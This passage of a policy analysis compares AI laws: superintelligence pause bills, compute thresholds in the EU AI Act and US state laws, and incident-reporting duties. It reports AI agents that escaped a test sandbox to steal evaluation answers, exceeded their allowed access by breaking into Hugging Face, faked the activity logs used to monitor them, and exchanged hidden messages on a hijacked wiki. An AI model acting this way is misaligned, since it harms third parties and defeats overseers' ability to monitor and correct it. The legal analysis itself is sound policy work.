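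The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to pursue limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on companies' voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it leaves open what an American rule would achieve if China continued development.

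The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, American developers could stop for a while without losing the lead, and the government could use the time to negotiate. Unless other countries stopped too, a permanent ban would eventually give up the lead and would still leave the world exposed to the danger that justified it, since losing control of a Chinese system could be just as irreversible as losing control of an American one.

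### Blocking models one at a time

Some people accept that governments may need to stop dangerous training but see no need to stop all of it. Amodei's plan, for example, would let the government block an individual model that presented an unacceptable risk. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

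Under the bill, the department would also make individual decisions, reviewing each developer's plans and approving each release once the pause ended. The disagreement is therefore largely about what developers may do while the government builds an agency that can make these decisions. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff and says "you hit the brakes", whereas Amodei would let most work continue.

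The irreversibility argument gives Sanders some support. A new agency will make mistakes, probably more of them in its first years. If one model it missed could cause a permanent disaster, it would be unwise to let developers train the most capable systems during that period. If the worst likely outcome is another hack, the agency can learn from its mistakes while training continues. Individual review can therefore replace a pause only if an agency can recognise a dangerous model before training, or stop the training soon enough.

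### What a ban would need from a framework

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a government would need much of what supporters of a framework want to build. It would have to define the forbidden system, find out who has enough computing power to train one, and send people who can inspect the work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND that aims to keep the US government's options open. It includes visibility into computing power, tools to verify international agreements, and regulatory expertise. RAND's strategy does not depend on a ban, but a government that had made these preparations could enforce one much sooner.

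An earlier Senate bill also combines the two approaches. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. The bill tracker Congress Docket describes its purpose as basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing. Yet the bill also defines artificial superintelligence, and it counts loss of control and scheming by an AI system, or attempts at either, as an "adverse AI incident". Officials could use the programme's reports to improve ordinary safety rules or to decide that a ban was necessary.

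A ban could also make those reports harder to get. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a developer that told the government its model had deceived its staff might be admitting to a crime, so its lawyers would have good reason to discourage tests that reveal such behaviour. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting companies from prosecution if they reported the behaviour promptly and stopped using the model, while keeping the penalties for companies that concealed it.

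## Can a statute define a system nobody has seen?

A reporting duty, a dormant trigger and a ban all need a definition of the AI systems they cover. The EU's first attempt, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, sorted AI by level of risk and missed a major class, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on these models later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

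Bommasani and colleagues describe four things a legislature can measure: the developer's size, the resources used to build the model, the model's abilities, and its effects once people use it. A developer can estimate training compute, one of those resources, while it is still budgeting for a model. It can test the model's abilities only after training and count its users only after release. A law that must apply before the system exists therefore has few alternatives to compute.

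### The thresholds in force

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

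The three American states share the higher threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $5 billion in one year avoids the heaviest duties until the next January.

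A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But in the bill texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a small company that trained an enormous model would not face those fines if it failed to report.

| Law | Compute threshold | Additional test | Who can change the compute threshold |
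|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for systemic risk | The Commission can designate other models | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |

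### Calculating training compute

A common approximation for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are mostly the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. The training program then uses about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust it.

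Consider a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a third of California's. The model's developer would therefore have the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but none of SB 53's duties for frontier models. To cross California's threshold, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens or give it about 1.1 trillion parameters.

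Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Two models advertised as the same size can therefore have different legal statuses. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers training compute.

Training compute also used to be a rough measure of a developer's wealth. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. At the same price per operation, 10^26 would have cost hundreds of millions. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross the threshold. This is a good reason for the American states to have a separate revenue test.

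### What training compute misses

Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. Suppose they halve the compute needed every year. An ability that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations today would then take 9 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, as computing got cheaper, more ordinary models would exceed it. No single threshold would fix both problems, because raising it would exempt the ordinary models but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

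Efficient models were already a problem for compute thresholds in 2025. That March, California's expert report, by Bommasani and colleagues, listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B as one of eight frontier models, but the state's law almost certainly does not count it as one. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, and training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Reaching the law's threshold of 10^26 would take more than 500 trillion tokens. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons similarly said that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, while large numbers of other models had probably passed the EU's threshold.

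A developer can make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of such output takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, even if training the larger model took a hundred times as many. An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation, and the National Law Review described the act as covering models made with it. The 2026 rewrite has no such provision. The EU's guidelines do better, because a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model did, although that alone doesn't put it in the systemic-risk class.

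The American laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the 10^26 threshold, although critics sometimes say that compute thresholds ignore everything after pretraining. But the total measures only the amount of computation, and a small amount of the right computation can add a lot of ability. If a developer uses 10% more compute for reinforcement learning on the 400-billion-parameter model, the total rises only to about 4 × 10^25, however much the model improves.

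The laws also leave out the computing power a model uses after training. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Writing 10,000 tokens instead of 100 takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power, but the amount used in training stays the same. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues already saw developers shifting computing power from training to use.

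Agents are even harder to define, because much of what makes them dangerous lies outside the model. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It argues that an advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model becomes highly agentic once somebody runs it in a loop and lets it change a database. On this view, regulators should look at the agent's instructions, permissions and surrounding software.

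Osmond and Jego are right that compute does not measure autonomy. But ability matters too, because a weak model with broad permissions is still bad at difficult work, and compute is some guide to ability. The larger gap in these laws is in who has to comply. A company could build an agent from five models that each took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Together they took 1.8 × 10^26, but the American laws count each model separately, so none of the five is a frontier model. Even if one did qualify, the duties would fall on whoever trained it. Osmond and Jego see a similar difficulty in the EU Act, which divides responsibility between a "provider" and a "deployer" even though a company that adds tools to somebody else's model does some of the work of both.

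SB 53 also excludes specialised models, because it covers only foundation models, which must be designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built solely to design proteins would fall outside the law however much compute was used to train it. SB 53 therefore has the same gap that Governor Newsom criticised in SB 1047.

### A cheap first filter

These failures would be decisive against using compute alone to identify dangerous models, which Bommasani and colleagues advise against. They think compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter that selects, with little effort, the developers that deserve a closer look.

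A compute threshold is appealing as a way to choose which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 10 of them have a dangerous ability, and a proper test costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If the threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the government finds those 8 for $50 million. The developers of the other 42 lose little, because their models only have to be tested. If the same threshold triggered a ban, the public would lose 42 harmless models and still face the two dangerous ones that fell below the threshold.

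A filter is only useful if officials can tell which developers it covers. Engineers have fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and a company that runs a data centre may be able to check a developer's figure. Risk tests are more relevant, but experts still disagree about which ones to trust. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI to warn that when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

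By this standard the EU has something close to a filter, and the American states do not. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model should be excluded despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can include a model that the threshold missed. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models, and it can consider benchmarks, the amount of training data, or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. In the three states, crossing 10^26 is enough to include a model. The burden on a developer wrongly included is fairly small, since most of the duties concern disclosure, but officials have no way to include a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

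The EU's flexibility makes the law less predictable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what regulators do not know about these models. A developer whose model was trained with just under 10^25 operations cannot be sure that the Act's strictest duties won't apply. This unpredictability would be a serious objection to a criminal ban. It is a weaker objection to a duty to supply information, such as Hadfield's proposed register, because regulators who lack information have a sensible reason to ask for it.

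### Changing the definition

A legislature that expects its definition to become outdated can let another body change it. The EU went furthest with this approach in Article 51 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to amend the compute thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement them with other benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so the EU does not have to pass a new law.

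The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on updating the 10^25 threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nine months later the Commission had still not committed to one, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The change requires only a new number, but governments lobby over that number as they would over a statute because it determines which companies have to comply.

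The Commission can move faster through guidelines, which explain how it reads the Act. Its consultation draft proposed about 10^22 operations as the test for a general-purpose model, and the final version, published in July 2025, raised this to 10^23 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission made that change within a few months, but it cannot use guidelines to change the 10^25 figure, which is in the Act itself.

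California relies on advice. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", because a fixed threshold will cover more developers as computing improves. The text of SB 53 archived by AGORA tells the Department of Technology what to consider:

- comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards
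- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

The last three closely follow the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, and all of them favour compute. An ability test would do worse on each, because its result comes late, takes expertise to produce and depends on access to the model. But the department must also keep the definition accurate as technology changes, which may favour an ability test, so it will have to decide how much accuracy to give up for convenience. It must also adopt a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes, so a future act of Congress could supply the definition.

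Davis Wright Tremaine calls the rulemaking authority of New York's new office broad, and the office can require more disclosure from developers the act already covers. But it probably cannot extend the act to new developers, because the bill text lets it make rules "to implement" the act and gives it no express power to change definitions. A court might well decide that replacing the 10^26 threshold with another figure amends the act instead of implementing it.

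A later New York bill would require the office to review a set of regulations every year and, where necessary, update them for new science, technical advances and critical safety incidents. The Illinois bill has no comparable rulemaking clause, and the first recommended updates are not due until January 2029. Another Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have had a state department review the definitions, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026.

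Waiting until 2029 could matter because many more models may exceed 10^26 operations by then. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful do now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the number grows at a steady rate, it will pass 100 around the time Illinois receives its first recommendations.

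A compromise would let an agency set the threshold anywhere between, say, 10^25 and 10^27, provided it publishes its reasons, and leave changes outside that range to the legislature. Companies would know the limits in advance, and officials could respond within months. The EU's experience suggests adding a deadline for each decision. If the agency had to raise, lower or publicly reaffirm the threshold every year, it couldn't avoid deciding just because a change would be controversial.

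### Which definitions have aged

The EU's 10^25 threshold has become outdated the fastest. It was meant to identify the most advanced models but is coming to include ordinary large ones. In 2024 the Commission said that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. By April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The figure of 10^26 has held up better, since it still selects only a few models. President Biden's executive order used it in 2023, the year from which Bertuzzi dates the EU's figure, so it is not a newer or better-informed estimate. It has lasted longer mainly because it started ten times higher, and the projections suggest that it will soon have the same problem. It has also never covered capable but efficient models such as QwQ-32B.

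Definitions that describe harm have aged less. The states define catastrophic risk by casualty and damage figures that would amount to a catastrophe whatever kind of machine contributed to it. No advance in AI has made that wording obsolete, although no event has tested it either. The states' description of a foundation model has also lasted, because it refers to broad data and general use instead of a particular technique. But it covers weak models as well as strong ones, so legislators still need a threshold to separate them.

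Laws that apply from training have an advantage over laws that apply from sale. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. This requirement anticipated a real risk, since the Hugging Face hack began in an internal test. The EU Act is less clear about internal models, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release.

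### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could settle the factual part of the dispute over compute thresholds by testing models on both sides of the line. Each year, independent evaluators would run the same tests for dangerous abilities on a sample of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and a sample trained with fewer, giving each model the tools and computing power a real user would have. If almost every dangerous model were above the threshold, legislators could keep using compute even for fairly strict duties. If a fifth of the dangerous models were below it, compute would still be a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, but a poor basis for deciding which models to forbid. If the proportion below the threshold rose each year, legislators would need to replace compute with another measure rather than adjust the threshold.

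The American laws will not produce this evidence by themselves. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it, and the law's other duties do not apply to those models. A state that collects information only about the models it covers cannot learn how many dangerous ones it has missed. The legislature could fix this cheaply by funding tests of a few dozen smaller models each year, starting with those whose weights anyone can download.

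Testing would not show whether governments can revise a definition in time. If California's legislature acts on the Department of Technology's first recommendations within a year or so, legislators will have good reason to write an imperfect definition now and correct it later. If it ignores the recommendations, and the Commission leaves the 10^25 threshold in place as more models pass it, legislators should assume that their first number will last for years.

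## Did reporting laws written in advance catch the first real cases?

A reporting law has to define which models it covers and which events companies must report, and the summer of 2026 was the first serious test of those definitions. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and since August 2025 EU law had required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Legislators finished both laws before any developer had disclosed that its models had attacked an outside company without being instructed to.

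### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said another was a more capable model it had not yet released.

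The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. Citing their findings, Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board they could share and 700 joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was small.

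Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models soon afterwards. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which its agents had taken over a German website. In each case the public learned of the event from a victim, a company's announcement, or outside researchers and reporters, and not from a report that a company had filed under an AI law.

### Applying California's definition

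Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) require actual harm. The hack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the law's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. The damage also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

That leaves the category for deception. It applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena examined these elements in July and found all of them uncertain.

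They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to complete its test with stolen answers. But the models might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now that METR and Redwood have found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use these logs to monitor their models, so falsifying them is hard to describe as anything but deception.

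The exception for evaluations probably does not apply either, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED also describes a case that fits the exception better. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and the model did so. It then went further and reached the wider internet, which is harder to excuse as part of the test.

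Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic-risk element is the hardest to satisfy. A break-in that injured nobody is far from mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do. But there is a reasonable argument that the element was met. SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's agents engaged in two of them, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The deception category also requires only an increase in risk, not a catastrophe.

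But the statute does not specify what the increase should be measured against, and a company's lawyer could defend either of two readings. The baseline could be outsiders' earlier estimates of the danger, which the hack raised, or it could be what the models could already do the day before, in which case the hack only revealed an existing risk.

The definition is much narrower than any one of its elements suggests, because an event must meet all of them. Suppose a lawyer sees an 80% chance that a court would find deception, a 90% chance that the evaluation exception does not apply, and a 30% chance that the event shows enough catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company must report is about 22%. Without the catastrophic-risk element, it would be 72%.

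Californian officials decided that SB 53 did not apply. At a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings. The faked logs might have changed the officials' decision if they doubted that there had been deception, but not if they doubted that there was a catastrophic risk.

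His answer may not be final. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general and the only person who can sue for penalties under SB 53, has opened an investigation into the hack. In December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, still called it "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold.

### What worked in California

Cal OES had a reporting channel ready. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence. Hugging Face could have reported as a member of the public, but the same definition applies to everyone, and the office does not have to review reports from anyone other than developers.

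Legislators had also thought about incidents inside AI companies. The reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's summaries might have contained a warning, but the public cannot find out because both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

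That secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from the summer's incidents. The known ones show that the definition misses important cases, but companies may have filed reports about others. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office's first anonymized summary, due in January 2027, should give some indication of whether companies have reported other incidents.

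KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking. A victim could therefore have to disclose an incident that the developer could legally keep secret.

### Applying the EU AI Act

The EU's harm threshold is much lower. An incident is serious if it causes any of the harms listed in the Act, even without catastrophe or deception. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, but the damage to the company's systems might count as serious harm to property. If the agents exposed personal data, the event might also count as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. In July KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to customers or partners.

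How much harm counts as "serious" is open to argument. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion this causes. Both developers who want to avoid reporting and regulators who want a report can exploit this vagueness.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadline at five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

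Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters calls this gap structural, because companies run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they sell it. He contrasts AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

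This argument works for a test that involves only unreleased models, but it is weaker here because OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol and did not describe it as unreleased. If Sol was already on the European market, Article 55 covered OpenAI as its provider, and a test of Sol in the summer of 2026 was not a test before release. But OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible, so the duty to report would depend on the model that did less of the damage. The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but in the Act that phrase refers to deliberate trials, so it fits an escape poorly.

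Contrary to Küsters, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to both the AI Office and the public. But they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

Small changes to the facts would produce such an incident. Suppose a developer is testing a single model that it has never released. The model escapes, breaks into a company's server, explores it and leaves without copying or damaging anything. On Küsters's reading, the Act does not apply because the test came before release. Even on a broader reading, the developer could argue that nobody suffered serious harm. Yet a government would learn almost as much about the model from this event as it did from the Hugging Face break-in.

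OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence that the European law worked. A company that has already announced an incident publicly risks little by also telling a regulator, and it may do so without accepting that the law requires it. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which further lowers the risk of reporting as a precaution.

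### The German wiki

The wiki incident is a harder case for both laws because it did little visible damage. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything.

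The takeover of an abandoned wiki was even less likely than the Hugging Face break-in to meet California's definition. Agents that send messages through an outside website may be evading their developer's monitoring, but it is hard to argue that this incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it.

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report with the Commission. He said incident reports are "not just a tick-box", because companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take, but he would not say when this one arrived. The Next Web notes that the date matters because Article 55 requires a report without undue delay and the incident began in the spring. A report sent in June would have given officials time to ask about other agents before the break-in at Hugging Face,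 while one sent in September would mostly have told them what researchers had already found.

No one has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. The Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

Penalties could explain why a company would do that. According to The Next Web, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine a company that makes such models up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly global turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation. A lawyer who is unsure whether an event counts therefore has much more reason to report it to the Commission than to California. Without the date of the report, though, this is a guess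 about OpenAI's motives.

Even a better-worded law cannot make a company report what it has not noticed, and in the wiki case none of the monitoring in place caught the takeover, according to The Next Web. However, a clear duty to report with a short deadline could have ended the leadership's weeks of silence.

### A wrong guess or a narrowed law?

One explanation for these gaps is that people who write laws in advance anticipate the wrong events. The legislature's findings in SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and the EU tied its reporting duty to models on the market. Both suggest that legislators expected incidents to come from released products, but the first major case came from an internal test. The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the idea of a model being dangerous before its release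 is still novel to policymakers. If this explanation is right, a legislature that had waited until the autumn of 2026 would have written a better definition.

SB 53's drafting history suggests a different explanation. Earlier drafts of the bill contained a broader definition, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The table compares that definition with the text Governor Newsom signed in September.

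| Type of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | Any case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
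| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft would very probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The faked logs would have qualified under the deception category, and the loss-of-control category might also have applied if the cost of the intrusion to Hugging Face counted as damage to its property. It is less clear whether the draft would have covered the wiki, because that depends on whether the agents' messages were a way of deceiving OpenAI. In either case, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report.

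The committee's second analysis of SB 53, from September 2025, lists the ways the bill had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reports that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

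The drafters had anticipated this kind of event. In July 2025, a year before the break-in, the bill had one category for models that deceive their developers and another for losses of control that cause only property damage. The committee had approved the bill 10 to 0 before the cuts. The narrowing of the bill explains California's failure much better than a lack of foresight does.

Even so, the wider definition could have led to a veto. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and if he had vetoed this bill too, it would have produced no reports. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". But the September analysis lists a dozen changes, and the governor's signature probably didn't depend on every one of them.

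There was also a good reason to limit which incidents developers had to report. METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. If developers had to report every time a model misled them, the state might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the serious ones. The legislature's mistake was to filter by catastrophic risk, which a company can seldom judge in the first days after an incident. A test of whether the model had affected anyone outside the company would have been easier to apply and would have covered both the break-in and the wiki.

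The EU's rules are a better example of a wrong guess. Their list of harms was broad enough to cover an unexpected kind of incident, but they exempted work before release on the assumption that a model in testing would stay inside the company. That was a sensible assumption for most products, because a prototype in a laboratory does not usually cause damage elsewhere.

If legislators lacked knowledge, waiting would have helped because the summer's incidents supplied it, but if they lacked only the votes, the incidents could help only by changing the politics. The incidents did change the politics in California. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but by August 2026 it was asking the state to strengthen the law. A government that relies on incidents to change people's minds risks serious harm before it acts.

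### Would SB 1047 have applied?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text of the vetoed bill mostly supports him. It would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The definition covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

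- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape or unauthorised use of a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm

OpenAI's agents did something nobody had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed. The bill's definition did not require deception or injury, and it made no exception for evaluations. The models would also have had to exceed the bill's compute and cost thresholds, which leading models in 2026 probably do.

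Wiener's claim is weakest on the requirement that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. This wording is close to the phrase in SB 53 that Arnold and Llerena had the most trouble with, and a cautious company could have made the same argument that a break-in with no casualties proves little about disasters. SB 1047 set a somewhat lower bar, since its critical harms included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. In the invented example, the lawyer would have one doubtful element to consider instead of three. If the chance of satisfying it were 40% rather than 30%, the chance that the company had to report would rise from 22% to 40%. SB 1047 was therefore more likely than SB 53 to apply, but its wording makes this less certain than Wiener suggests.

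The state also may not have been able to do much to a company that kept quiet. The bill reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and a late report alone would rarely do either.

It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on unreasonably risky models did not cover testing, so the ban would not have stopped OpenAI's test, although the bill's safety duties before training would have applied. Calvin argued that the bill would have required companies to take additional measures against losses of control and would have started setting up mandatory audits. A good auditor might have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests, but nobody can say whether the auditor would have found the flaw.

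Auditors with a legal mandate would at least have faced fewer restrictions after the event. METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. OpenAI also limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Calvin said it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

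### Attempts to amend SB 53

SB 53 provides for updates to only some of its parts, although Newsom's office said when defending it in September that the law was designed to be updated. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that let companies comply by following equivalent federal rules, but it has no general power to add new kinds of incident, so only the legislature can correct the incident definition, which is the part of the law that failed.

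On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI published its own request on 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session, which ended without any change to the definition. OpenAI's narrow wording would have covered the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the German wiki, where no one has shown that the agents obtained anything confidential.

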